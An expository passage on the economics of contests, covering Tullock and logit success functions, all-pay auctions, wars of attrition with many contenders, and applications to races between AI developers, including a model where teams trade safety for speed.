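# Races with many contenders: all-pay contests, wars of attrition and models of AI development

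## What makes a competition a race, and who pays for it?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which several parties spend money, time or effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. Firms trying to patent the same invention are in a contest, as are litigants, lobbyists, armies and sports clubs. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, identifies two features that distinguish contests from ordinary production. A contender's inputs produce a probability of winning instead of goods, and that probability falls whenever a rival tries harder. In ordinary production, a factory's output does not fall because another factory runs longer hours.

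A race is a contest to arrive first or to be the last to give up. There is not enough of the prize for everyone, and in the extreme case, which economists call winner-take-all, second place is worth nothing. The *n* contenders may be firms, laboratories or states. Economists care as much about what the contenders spend as about who wins. If three firms each spend 30 million dollars pursuing a monopoly worth 100 million, together they use up 90 per cent of its value to settle who gets it. That percentage is the contest's rent dissipation, where a "rent" is the extra profit from a privileged position. Dissipation need not be pure waste, because the losers may still have learned something useful, which is more plausible for a firm in a patent race than for a lobbyist.

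The theory has several origins. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that money spent on capturing an artificial privilege is a loss to society. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, by Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, recounts that in early versions of the theory contenders spent exactly one dollar for every dollar of prize. Most later work on such "rent seeking" has used the game from Tullock's 1980 paper. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), the biologist Maynard Smith analysed displays in which two animals posture without fighting and the one that carries on longer wins. Economists later applied his model to price wars. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the study of patent races to papers from 1979 and 1980 by Loury, by Lee and Wilde, and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, which related the structure of a market to the speed of its research.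 *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave the first formal model of a race to build AI, in which contenders get ahead by neglecting safety instead of by spending money.

### From effort to a chance of winning

Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, compete for one prize worth 100 million dollars. (All later sums are in millions.) A spends 20, and B and C spend 10 each. A contest success function is a rule that turns all the contenders' efforts, here their spending, into each one's chance of winning. When contenders can divide the prize, these chances can instead be read as shares of it.

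Tullock's version is the ratio form. Each contender's chance is its own effort, raised to a power *m*, divided by the sum of all efforts raised to the same power:

pᵢ = xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ)

With *m* = 1, laboratory A wins with probability 20/40, or 50 per cent. The exponent measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 3, the same spending gives A an 80 per cent chance. As *m* approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort has no effect, and as it grows without limit, Jia and colleagues note, the highest spender is certain to win.

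In the logit form the chances depend on the differences between efforts, not on their ratios:

pᵢ = exp(k·xᵢ) / (exp(k·x₁) + exp(k·x₂) + … + exp(k·xₙ))

Here *k*, like *m* in the ratio form, sets how much spending affects the chance of winning. With *k* = 0.1, A's chance is about 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent it has under the ratio form with *m* = 1. If all three laboratories double their spending, A's chance under the ratio form stays at 50 per cent, because A still spends twice as much as each rival. Under the logit form it rises to 79 per cent, because A's lead has grown from 10 to 20. A laboratory that spends nothing has no chance under the ratio form if any other laboratory spends something, but keeps some chance under the logit form.

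Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, reasoned from battles. He expected the ratio form to fit an open field with full information, and the logit form to fit terrain with refuges, where the victor tires and gets distracted. Both forms can also be derived from assumptions about luck. The ratio form follows if a contender's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor with a suitable distribution, and the logit form can follow if luck is added to effort instead. These arguments don't establish which form describes a given industry, so a result that holds under only one of them deserves some suspicion.

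Both forms also assume that the odds between two contenders depend only on their own efforts. If a fourth laboratory, D, joins and spends 10, A's chance under the ratio form with *m* = 1 drops from 50 to 40 per cent, but A is still twice as likely to win as B. The assumption seems doubtful if D is pursuing the same technical approach as B, because D's entry would then probably hurt B more than A.

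### Equilibrium, chance and information

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each contender, in which none could do better by changing only its own. Under the ratio form with *m* = 1, the three laboratories are in equilibrium when each spends 22.2. Each then has a one-in-three chance of winning the 100 and an expected profit of 11.1. If A alone raised its spending to 30, its chance would rise to 40 per cent but its expected profit would fall to 10.3. If A alone cut its spending to 15, its expected profit would fall to 10.2. An equilibrium can still be bad for the group. If all three could bind themselves to spend 5 each, they would have the same chances and an expected profit of 28.3 each.

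Under the ratio form, it can never be an equilibrium for all three laboratories to spend nothing, because any one of them could raise its chance of winning from a third to certainty by spending the smallest sum. Hirshleifer considered this a flaw, because rivals do sometimes leave each other in peace. His example under the logit form has two contenders, a prize of 100 and *k* = 0.04. Both can spend nothing and expect 50 each, and neither gains by starting to compete. This kind of peace is possible only when the contest's decisiveness is low.

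Sometimes no set of fixed choices is stable. Suppose the highest spender always wins and nobody gets their money back. If all three laboratories spend 40, any of them would rather spend 41. If all three spend 100, each loses money on average and would rather stay out. If one spends more than the others, the others would rather have spent nothing. The leader would then want to cut its own budget to almost nothing, and the others would come back in. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, prove that this game has equilibria only in mixed strategies. In a mixed strategy, a contender picks its spending at random, according to fixed probabilities, so that rivals cannot aim just above it. Individual contenders need not randomize. Maynard Smith pointed out that a population in which each animal always behaves the same way, but different animals persist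 for different lengths of time, also meets the equilibrium condition.

The apparent randomness may also arise because contenders know things about themselves that their rivals do not. Under complete information, every laboratory knows what the prize is worth to each of the others and how able each of them is, whereas under private information it knows this only about itself and has to estimate it for the rest. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) observe that in contests of endurance, publicly known prize values lead to mixed strategies, while private information can lead to pure ones, in which each contender follows a definite plan based on what it alone knows. Mixed and pure strategies may look the same to an outsider. Armstrong and colleagues add a case in which teams do not know even their own capability, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. They thought this was close to the state of AI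 research in 2013.

Races also unfold over time, so they require a stricter idea of equilibrium. Suppose A announces that it will spend 150 on the prize of 100 if C enters. C could stay out in a Nash equilibrium, because A would then never have to carry out the threat. Subgame perfection rules this out by requiring each contender's plan to be its best choice from every point onward, including points the race never reaches. Once C has entered, it makes no sense for A to spend 150 to win 100, so C can ignore the announcement.

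The usual way to find such equilibria is to reason backwards from the last decision. Fudenberg and Koh do this for firms that see immediately when a rival stops, and whose progress raises a shared hazard, the risk of a disaster that would end every firm's payoffs. Past a certain point, even a firm left alone in the race would prefer to stop. If three firms, A, B and C, have reached that point, C would stop once A and B had. B knows this, so it would stop once A had. A, expecting both to follow, can safely stop first.

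### Three rules for who pays

Effort is costly in all of these games, but they differ in who bears the cost and when. In an all-pay auction, every contender loses what it spends, and the highest spender wins the prize. In a war of attrition, each contender pays for as long as it stays in, and the winner stops paying when its last rival quits. In *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, Krishna and Morgan (1994) compare the two as sealed-bid auctions. Losers pay their own bids in both, while the winner pays its own bid in the all-pay auction and only the second-highest bid in the war of attrition.

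In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a safety race, each team has some capability and chooses a safety level, the probability that its technology causes no disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Only the winner's technology is used, so only the winner's safety level affects the chance of a disaster, but a disaster leaves every team with nothing. If a rival wins safely, a team gets the value of the prize reduced in proportion to its enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the rival's victory is as good as the team's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

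The table applies each rule to the same numbers: 60 for laboratory A, 40 for B and 10 for C. In the all-pay auction, they are the sums each laboratory spends. In the war of attrition, they are the most each will pay before it quits. In the safety race, they are the percentage points of safety each gives up, assuming that the laboratories are equally capable and enmity is 0.5. These choices are arbitrary and only illustrate who bears the burden under each rule.

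| Rule | Who bears the cost | A (60) | B (40) | C (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | Each contender, in full | Wins: 100 − 60 = 40 | −40 | −10 |
| War of attrition | Each contender, until it quits or the last rival does | Wins: 100 − 40 = 60 | −40 | −10 |
| Safety race | Everyone, but only for the winner's shortcut | Wins: 40% chance of 100 = 40 | 40% chance of 50 = 20 | 40% chance of 50 = 20 |

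B's shortcut in the safety race was four times as large as C's, but this made no difference to anyone. If all three had kept to full safety and left the result to chance, each could have expected about 67.

Contenders are willing to spend more in a war of attrition than in an all-pay auction, which can offset the gap between the first two rows. Suppose that each laboratory privately knows what the prize is worth to it, with all values from 0 to 100 equally likely, and fixes its limit in advance. By the formulas of Krishna and Morgan, a laboratory that values the prize at 80 spends 34 in the all-pay auction but will hold out up to 60 in the war of attrition, because it hopes to pay less than its limit. On average it pays 34 in both. The range of possible spending is wider in the war of attrition. A laboratory that values the prize at 99 never spends more than 65 in the all-pay auction, but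 in the war of attrition it is prepared to spend over 330, more than three times what it could win. If the laboratories' estimates of the prize tend to be high or low together, as they would when all of them read the same evidence about the technology, the war of attrition costs them at least as much on average as the all-pay auction, and often more.

### What a fourth contender changes

When D joins the all-pay auction, an extra million is less likely to bring a laboratory victory because there is one more rival to beat, yet the money is still lost whether it wins or not. Each laboratory therefore spends less on average, by just enough that the expected total among equal contenders equals the value of the prize, however many there are.

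In a war of attrition, the effect of extra contenders depends on whether those who quit can stop paying. If they can, Klemperer and Bulow find in *The Generalized War of Attrition* that the surplus contenders leave at once. With a single prize, only two fight on, as Agastya and McAfee (2006) spell out in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*. If those who quit must keep paying until the whole contest ends, as can happen when firms fight over a technical standard, the extra contenders don't affect how long each of the others holds out.

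The safety race lacks this restraint. A laboratory that gives up one more point of safety bears the added risk only if it wins, much as a bidder at an ordinary auction pays only if it wins. With three equal laboratories that happens one time in three, and with ten, one time in ten, so the risk a laboratory expects to bear from its own shortcut falls as the field grows. The benefit need not fall. In the simplest version, where teams know nobody's capability, Armstrong and colleagues calculate that a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. Adding contenders can therefore make each one less careful with everyone's survival, whereas in an all-pay auction it makes each one bid more cautiously. Armstrong and colleagues did find an exception: when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability counts for much more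 than risk-taking, extra teams lower the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field.

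## If everyone pays and only the top spender wins, how much is spent?

In this all-pay auction, equally able laboratories compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them. No fixed budget is stable, so each laboratory picks its spending at random. A laboratory will randomize among several budgets only if they are all equally profitable, since otherwise it would always use the best one. This condition determines the probabilities.

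Let v be the value of the prize and F(x) the probability that a given rival spends no more than x. A laboratory that spends x beats all n − 1 rivals with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected profit is v·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ − x. If all the laboratories behave alike, the budgets they use must go down to zero, because a laboratory at a positive minimum would be sure to lose and would rather save its money. A budget of almost nothing almost never wins and yields a profit of zero. Every other budget in the mix must therefore yield zero too:

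v·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ − x = 0, so F(x) = (x/v)^(1/(n−1)) for x between 0 and v

With two laboratories, each is equally likely to choose any budget between 0 and 100. With three, each spends less than 25 half the time. With ten, each spends less than 0.2 about half the time, but more than 50 about one time in fourteen. In a large field, therefore, most laboratories spend very little and a few spend heavily.

Baye and colleagues point out that if every contender expects zero profit and one of them always wins the prize, their expected total spending must equal the prize's value, v. Each of the n contenders therefore spends v/n on average, for any n of two or more.

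More contenders do change how the total divides between winner and losers. The highest of n budgets is below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, and its average is vn/(2n − 1). With two laboratories, the winner spends 66.7 on average and the loser 33.3. With ten, the winner spends 52.6 on average and the nine losers spend 47.4 in total. The winner's average approaches 50 as the field grows. If only the winner's work is useful, a larger field produces less useful work for the same total spending.

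The total also becomes harder to predict as the number of laboratories grows. Its standard deviation is about 41 with two laboratories and 65 with ten. Sometimes the contenders together spend more than the prize is worth, although none of them expects a loss. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1999), in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calculate that the probability of this is 0.50 with two contenders and falls toward 0.44 as the number grows. Total spending above the value of the prize therefore doesn't show that the contenders miscalculated.

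### Equal contenders who behave differently

With two equal contenders there is no other equilibrium. With three or more, Baye and colleagues found infinitely many, most of which earlier work had missed. In one of them, laboratory C spends nothing half the time and otherwise spends between 25 and 100. A and B also spend less than 25 half the time, but they spread those budgets evenly between 0 and 25 instead of bunching them near zero. C would therefore lose money on average if it spent anything between 0 and 25. If it spent 10, for example, it would beat both rivals only 4 per cent of the time, so its expected winnings would be 4. On average A and B spend 35.4 each and C spends 29.2, so the total is still 100.

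The cut-off could be any number up to 100, not just 25. At 100, C never spends anything, and A and B compete as if C did not exist.

In a real race, a laboratory that stays out may be just as able as those that compete, so the number of active contenders is weak evidence of how many could compete. Two active contenders are enough to spend, on average, the full value of the prize. The theory also gives no single prediction for the winner's effort, which averages 60 if all three laboratories behave alike and 66.7 if C stays out. In their 1990 working paper, Baye and colleagues admitted that it was unclear how rational players should play the game, let alone how real players do.

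### When one contender is stronger

Now let the prize be worth 100 to A, 80 to B and 60 to C, and let all three know this. B will never spend more than 80, so A can be sure of a profit of 20 by spending just over 80. If A always did this, however, B would give up and A would be wasting money. Both must therefore randomize, and each one's probabilities have to keep the other indifferent:

- A must leave B with zero profit at every budget x that B uses. This requires 80·F_A(x) − x = 0, so A spreads its spending evenly between 0 and 80.
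- B must leave A with a profit of 20 at every budget. This requires 100·F_B(x) − x = 20, so B spends nothing 20 per cent of the time and otherwise spreads its spending evenly over the same range.

A spends 40 on average and wins 60 per cent of the time. B spends 32, wins 40 per cent of the time and breaks even. C stays out, because it would have to beat both of them: a budget of 60 would win 60 per cent of the time, for a gain of 36. Hillman and Riley established the general result in 1989. If the two highest values, v₁ and v₂, differ from each other and from all the rest, only those two contenders compete, and their expected total spending is

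v₂/2 + v₂²/(2v₁) = v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁)

This comes to 72 in the example, and it would stay the same if C dropped out or ten more laboratories like C joined.

The values can also represent ability. Suppose B wants the prize as much as A does but pays 1.25 dollars for work that costs A one dollar. B then behaves as if it valued the prize at 80, but the figures now measure effort instead of money. B's 32 units of effort cost it 40 dollars, and A also pays 40, so the two laboratories together pay 80.

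A wider gap between the contenders' values reduces spending. If the prize is worth 80 to both A and B, they spend 80 in total on average. If it is worth 160 to A and still 80 to B, they spend 60, and the total approaches 40 as A's value rises further. A's average spending stays at 40 throughout. The whole reduction comes from B, which stays out more often because it knows how much A would be willing to spend.

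The rule that only two compete depends on there being a clear runner-up. Baye and colleagues consider a public utility for which several firms want a monopoly while a consumer organization opposes them, and the regulator sides with whoever lobbies hardest. Suppose there are two firms, and the monopoly would earn its owner 100 but cost consumers 200, made up of that 100 and another 100 from trade that no longer takes place. The consumers then have the most at stake, and the firms tie for second. In one equilibrium only one firm lobbies, total spending averages 75 and the consumers win 75 per cent of the time. In another, both firms lobby equally hard, total spending averages about 72.4 and the consumers win about 72.4 per cent of the time. If lobbying is pure waste, the saving in the second case exactly offsets the harm from more frequent monopoly. If some of the money does some good, society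 is better off when only one firm lobbies.

### Barring the favourite

An organizer who profits from the contenders' spending may do better by excluding the strongest of them. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) derived this exclusion principle in *Rigging the lobbying process*, for a politician who collects what lobbyists spend. In the example with values of 100, 80 and 60, barring A would reduce total spending from 72 to 52.5. But if C's value were 78, barring A would raise it to 77. Exclusion raises spending in this example only if C's value is above about 74.5, because the contenders behind the favourite have to be close to each other. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, suggests that this may explain why organizers narrow the field for some political prizes. For anyone who wants less spending, it is better to leave a dominant contender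 in the race.

This advice is risky when contenders don't know each other's values. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, studied two contenders who each know their own value but only the range of the other's. If the two start out equal, making one slightly stronger leads both to spend more, however little uncertainty there is.

By his formulas, if each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the two spend 33.3 in total on average. If A's range extends to 120, A's average spending rises from 16.7 to 19.3, B's rises from 16.7 to 17.0, and the total reaches 36.3. If both values were known, raising A's from 100 to 120 while B's stayed at 100 would reduce the total from 100 to 91.7. B gives up when A's advantage is overwhelming, whether or not the values are private. But a small lead reduces spending only if everyone knows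 exactly who is ahead and by how much, which seems a strong assumption to make about rival laboratories.

### When costs follow no simple pattern

In the examples so far, a laboratory that is worse than its rival is worse at every level of effort. Real contenders may have advantages at different levels. A firm with a good existing product can reach a modest standard cheaply but may struggle to go beyond it. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel 2008, published in *Econometrica* in 2009) shows how to calculate each contender's expected profit in such cases without first finding the equilibrium.

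Each contender chooses a score, and the highest score wins. A contender's reach is the highest score it could choose without losing money if it were certain to win. The threshold is the second-highest reach. (With two prizes, it is the third-highest reach, and so on.) A contender's power is the profit it would make by winning at the threshold. Siegel proved that a contender's expected profit equals its power if that is positive, and is otherwise zero.

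Suppose that the prize is worth 100 to each of three laboratories, and that a score of 50 costs A 80, B 100 and C 130. The threshold is B's reach, which is 50, and A's power is 20. A can secure a profit of about 20 by scoring just over 50, because either rival would lose money by matching that score, even if it won. A also can't expect more than 20. If A always stayed well below 50, B could score slightly under 50, win for certain and make a profit, which would contradict B's expected profit of zero. So A must sometimes score close to 50 or higher, where even certain victory brings it no more than about 20. A must expect the same profit from every score it uses, so its expected profit is 20. B and C expect zero profit, so the three together must spend 100 − 20 = 80 on average.

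C may still compete if it can reach low scores cheaply enough, perhaps because of earlier work. A and B then cannot keep it out, and all three laboratories spend money. Siegel shows that only two contenders take part if the runner-up has lower costs than the weaker contenders at every score. Otherwise more may take part, but total spending is still 80.

The number of contenders therefore matters less than how good the second-best one is. Adding a fourth laboratory with a reach below 50 changes neither anyone's profit nor the total spent, although it may change who spends what. If the fourth laboratory is as good as A, the threshold rises to A's reach, A's profit falls to zero and total spending rises to 100.

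At the other extreme, suppose C's earlier work already gives it a score that would cost A and B 100 or more to match. In one equilibrium, C then wins and nobody spends any more. But in an ordinary all-pay auction, where everyone starts from zero, even a contender with much lower running costs has to keep spending.

The result can fail when two contenders are exactly tied at the threshold and the contenders are not all identical. Siegel constructs an equilibrium in which a laboratory with low costs at low scores but prohibitive costs at high ones takes almost the entire value of the prize. This equilibrium disappears if either rival values the prize slightly differently, so it is hard to take seriously as a forecast.

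### When the top spender may lose

Luck softens the contest. In Tullock's version with decisiveness 1, a laboratory that spends x while all the contenders together spend S wins with probability x/S. One more dollar increases its expected winnings by v(S − x)/S², and the laboratory stops when this has fallen to one dollar. If n equal contenders all stop at the same point, S = nx and

x = v(n − 1)/n², so total spending is v(n − 1)/n

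Two laboratories together spend half the value of the prize, and each further entrant brings the total closer to the full value, though it never gets there. The table compares these totals with those in the symmetric equilibrium of the all-pay auction, for a prize of 100.

| Number of equal contenders | All-pay: average spending of each | All-pay: total | All-pay: average highest spending | Tullock: spending of each | Tullock: total | Tullock: profit of each |
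|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 100 | 66.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 100 | 60.0 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 100 | 55.6 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 100 | 52.6 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 1.0 |

In both contests, each laboratory spends less as the field grows. But a tenth entrant raises total spending only in the Tullock contest, because two equal laboratories in the all-pay auction already spend, on average, the full value of the prize.

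Weak contenders also have better prospects when luck plays a part. With values of 100, 80 and 60 and decisiveness 1, all three laboratories compete, spending about 25, 18.5 and 7.6, and C wins 15 per cent of the time. Total spending is 51 instead of 72. Even if C's value were 78, barring A would now reduce the total from about 57 to 39.5 instead of raising it.

The two models' predictions get closer as decisiveness rises. Under the ratio form, the same calculation with exponent m gives total spending of m(n − 1)/n times the prize. The formula fails when m is too large. With ten contenders and m = 3, it implies that they spend a total of 270 on a prize worth 100, and any of them would do better by spending nothing. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* places the limit at m = n/(n − 1), where the formula's total equals the value of the prize. This limit is 2 for two contenders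 and about 1.1 for ten. Beyond it, contenders randomize, and their expected total spending never exceeds the prize.

With two contenders, expected spending can equal the whole prize, as in the all-pay auction, even when luck still plays a large part in who wins. Kirkegaard cites a proof by Alcalde and Dahm that, whenever m is at least 2, there is an equilibrium with the same expected spending as in that auction. At m = 2, a laboratory that outspends its only rival by 10 per cent wins just 55 per cent of the time.

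### A race for artificial general intelligence

The economists Naudé and Dimitri have applied this kind of model to the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match human intelligence on all kinds of problems. They call it an all-pay contest, but the top spender does not win for certain. The odds resemble Tullock's, with an added chance that everyone fails:

pᵢ = aᵢ·xᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

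Here aᵢ is the highest probability of success that the team's technology allows, and bᵢ measures how hard the research is for that team. The more unusual assumption is that each team maximizes its probability of winning rather than its profit, and stops only when further spending would make it expect a loss.

If the prize is 100 and each unit of research costs one dollar, team i breaks even when total spending by both teams reaches 100·aᵢ − bᵢ. Naudé and Dimitri call this number, in a more general form, the team's competition coefficient. Suppose A has a = 0.6, B has a = 0.5, and b is 10 for both. Their coefficients are then 50 and 40. A spends 50, succeeds half the time and breaks even. Since that total exceeds B's limit of 40, B would lose money on any budget and stays out. By the same reasoning, with any number of teams, only those tied for the highest coefficient enter, which will usually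 mean a single team. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the field is unlikely to be very large.

The conclusion depends heavily on what the teams are assumed to want. Naudé and Dimitri show that more teams can enter if the stronger team maximizes profit while the weaker one still maximizes its chance of winning. In the example, A would then cut its spending to 8.3 and B would enter with 31.7, making the weaker team more likely to win. If both maximized profit, as economists usually assume, both would enter, with A spending about 14.6 and B about 10.5. So the model predicts a nearly empty field because it assumes the leader cares so much about winning that it spends its entire profit. This may be true of some AI developers, but the model can't be used to check whether it is.

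Naudé and Dimitri cite the dominance of Amazon, IBM and Google in American patent applications for machine learning as evidence that the race has few contenders. Patent counts are a poor measure of who is competing, because a company can patent many narrow applications without trying to build general intelligence, and a laboratory that is trying to build it may patent very little.

Naudé and Dimitri also propose a tax on the winner that rises with the danger of its technology. In the example, a tax of 50 per cent on the prize would reduce A's limit from 50 to 20, and a tax of more than 83 per cent would keep A out altogether. The tax would reduce spending on research, but the teams in the model do not choose a level of safety. A small field makes AI easier to control only if fewer teams take more care, and for that claim Naudé and Dimitri rely on earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues.

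## When many firms try to outlast each other, who quits and when?

In a war of attrition, costs grow each month until somebody gives up, unlike the fixed budgets in an all-pay auction. Suppose firms A and B are each losing 1 million a month in a market with room for only one of them, and having the market to itself would be worth 100 million to either firm.

Staying for another month costs A 1, and this pays off only if B quits during that month. A is therefore indifferent between quitting and staying if B's chance of quitting is 1 per cent a month. If λ_B is B's quitting rate and v_A is the value of the prize to A, the condition is

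λ_B·v_A = 1, so λ_B = 1/v_A

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives an equilibrium from this condition in which both firms quit at random at these constant rates. The rates never change because money already spent is gone either way, so A faces the same choice in month 60 as in month 1.

On average, one firm quits after 50 months, by which time the two have spent 100 between them. This equals the value of the prize, as does average total spending in the all-pay auction with two equal contenders. Total spending in that auction never exceeds 200, but it does in about one war of attrition in seven.

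In another equilibrium, A never quits and B leaves on the first day, and in a third, B stays and A leaves. A's plan resembles the threat to spend 150 on a prize of 100. Subgame perfection rules out that threat but allows A's plan, because A never has to commit the whole sum. At every moment A expects B to leave in the next, so staying a little longer costs almost nothing and should win 100. These equilibria waste no money, but the model does not determine which firm leaves. The firms also cannot both fight on until a known date when one of them runs out of money, because that firm would be sure to lose and would do better to quit on the first day.

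In the random equilibrium, the firm that values the prize more tends to quit sooner. If the prize is worth 100 to A and 80 to B, A must quit at a rate of 1.25 per cent a month to keep B indifferent between staying and quitting, while B quits at 1 per cent. A therefore wins only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent in the all-pay auction with the same values. Levin finds this strange and suggests that it may be more realistic for B to quit immediately.

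### Does it matter whether firms see each other leave?

A war of attrition between two firms ends when one quits, but with three or more it can continue, and the remaining firms may or may not learn that a rival has left. In 1989, Haigh and Cannings extended Maynard Smith's model to larger groups in two versions, which *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (Helgesson and Wennberg, 2018) calls dynamic and static. In the dynamic version, every player sees each exit and then chooses again how long to wait for the next one. In the static version, each player chooses a waiting time at the start and must keep to it.

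Both versions allow a different prize for each place. For the dynamic version, Haigh and Cannings proved that there is a single evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a few players with a different strategy cannot displace. With N players, each one still present in round k draws a waiting time at random, with an average of

(N − k)·(Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ)

where Vₖ is the prize for leaving in round k, and the last player gets V_N. Suppose that three firms compete and that third place is worth nothing, second place 40 and first place 100. In the first round, each firm's waiting time averages 80 months, so the earliest exit comes after 26.7 months on average. The other two then draw waiting times that average 60, and one of them leaves after about 30 more months. If second place were worth almost nothing, the first round would end almost at once, and nearly all the fighting would be between the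 last two.

Theorists know much less about the static version. Haigh and Cannings found cases with a unique stable strategy and cases with none. Helgesson and Wennberg prove that the two versions follow the same course as the number of players grows without limit, presumably because a single exit then changes little for those who remain. If the prizes rise evenly from 0 to 100, 1 per cent of the original players leave each month and the war lasts 100 months. Everyone breaks even, because the prize for leaving grows as fast as the cost of staying. Their result requires prizes that rise smoothly from one place to the next, so it doesn't cover a winner-take-all race.

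The sealed auction of Krishna and Morgan is also a static war, but with a single prize and private values. In the earlier example, with all values from 0 to 100 equally likely, a laboratory that values the prize at 80 will spend up to 60 against two rivals. Its limit would be 81 against one rival and only 10 against nine, because with nine rivals it has a 13 per cent chance of having the highest value and cannot wait to see whether most of them leave early. The model suits firms that commit money in secret, but firms that can see their rivals' factories close have reason to behave differently.

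### More firms than prizes

Klemperer and Bulow analysed the version in which every firm sees when another quits. N + K firms compete for N equal prizes, so the contest ends once K firms have quit. Each firm privately knows how much it values a prize, and all firms know the distribution these values are drawn from. A firm pays 1 a month while it competes. After quitting, it pays c a month until the contest ends, where c is between 0 and 1.

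Levin explains c with a faculty meeting that cannot end until five people have agreed to join a tedious committee. The prize is staying off the committee. If volunteers must stay and pay attention until the meeting ends, c is 1. If they must stay but can do other work, c is between 0 and 1. If they can go home, c is 0.

The derivation starts from the last exit, when N + 1 firms remain and only one has to leave. At this point c is irrelevant, because the next exit ends the contest. Let T(v) be the time at which a firm with value v quits. To outlast rivals whose values lie between v and v + dv, it has to stay for an extra T′(v)·dv months. The chance that a given rival's value lies in that interval, given that it is at least v, is h(v)·dv, where h is the hazard rate of values: their density at v divided by the probability of a value above v. The firm has N rivals, and the exit of any one of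 them would win it a prize worth v. The cost of staying balances the expected gain when

T′(v) = N·v·h(v)

Now suppose that k surplus firms remain, with k at least 2, and that the firm with the lowest remaining value, v, is about to quit. Staying slightly longer has almost no chance of winning it a prize, because at least two rivals would have to leave in that short time. It can only change its costs. If it stays until a firm with value v + dv would leave, it pays the full rate of 1 for that stretch. If it quits now, the contest has k − 1 surplus firms, and it pays only c while the remaining firms wait out the same range of values. Its later costs are the same in both cases. It is therefore indifferent only if the stretch with k surplus firms takes c times as long as the stretch with k − 1. Each surplus firm beyond the first multiplies the waiting time by c, which gives Levin's general rule:

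T(v) = cᵏ⁻¹·N·∫ x·h(x) dx

The integral runs from the lowest value that may still be in the contest up to v. Levin states that this is the only symmetric equilibrium, meaning the only one in which firms with the same value follow the same plan.

If values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, h(x) is 1/(1 − x), and a contest with one surplus firm has the waiting time

T(v) = N·(−v − ln(1 − v))

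With one prize, the waiting time is 0.193 for a value of 0.5 and 1.403 for a value of 0.9. On the scale used so far, a firm that values the prize at 50 waits 19 months, and one that values it at 90 waits 140 months. With two prizes and three firms, each would wait twice as long, because either of its two rivals could end the contest by leaving.

Suppose instead that three firms compete for one prize and c is 0.5. The firm with a value of 50 now plans to leave after 9.7 months if no other firm has left. If a firm with a value of 30 leaves first, after 2.8 months, the pace halves, and the firm with a value of 50 then waits up to 13.6 months more.

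### When quitting does not stop the losses

If c is 1, the factor cᵏ⁻¹ is always 1, so extra firms and early exits don't change how long each of the other firms holds out. A firm that expects to lose gains nothing by leaving sooner, because it would keep paying at the same rate and the contest would last just as long.

In a fight over a technical standard, every firm suffers until the industry settles on one, even firms that have given up on their own proposals. Farrell and Simcoe describe standards committees where engineers may hope to search together for the best design, but firms with a stake in particular technologies hold out until one side concedes. A shared hazard has a similar effect, because a firm that stops is still exposed to what its rivals do.

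As c approaches 0, every exit except the last happens almost immediately, leaving N + 1 firms to fight over N prizes. The K − 1 firms that leave at once are those with the lowest values, even though values are private, because all firms follow the same schedule, in which firms with lower values quit sooner. Klemperer and Bulow associate this case with natural oligopolies, markets that can support only a few firms, where a company that closes its plant stops losing money. The result applies to very small values of c, but Levin notes that no symmetric equilibrium exists when c is exactly 0.

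The table applies the rule to a single prize, with values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

| Number of firms | Average value to the winner | Total spending, c near 0 | Total spending, c = 0.5 | Total spending, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 161 | 308 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 81.8 | 368 | 1,111 |

When c is close to 0, extra firms raise total spending only because the last two are likely to value the prize more highly. When c is 1, ten firms together spend about eleven times the highest possible value of the prize. The contest lasts until the firm with the second-highest value quits, and all ten firms pay until then. That value tends to be higher in a larger field, so the contest tends to last longer, even though no firm stays longer than it would have against a single rival. Most of the firms would be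 better off if they had never entered the industry. The model starts with every firm already inside, so it cannot show how many would have stayed out.

### Unequal firms

So far, every firm with a private value has drawn it from the same distribution. Real contenders have reputations, and rivals may expect one firm to care more about winning than another does.

Levin begins with a small change to the two-firm war with known values. Suppose that each firm has a small probability, z, of being a stubborn type that never quits. The multiple equilibria then disappear. An ordinary firm has no reason to stay once it is sure that its rival is stubborn, so the ordinary types of both firms must run out at the same moment. In the random equilibrium, however, A quits faster than B. For both to finish together, B has to do some of its quitting at the start. If neither firm would pay anything after the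 war ends, B leaves on the first day with probability

1 − z^(1 − v_B/v_A)

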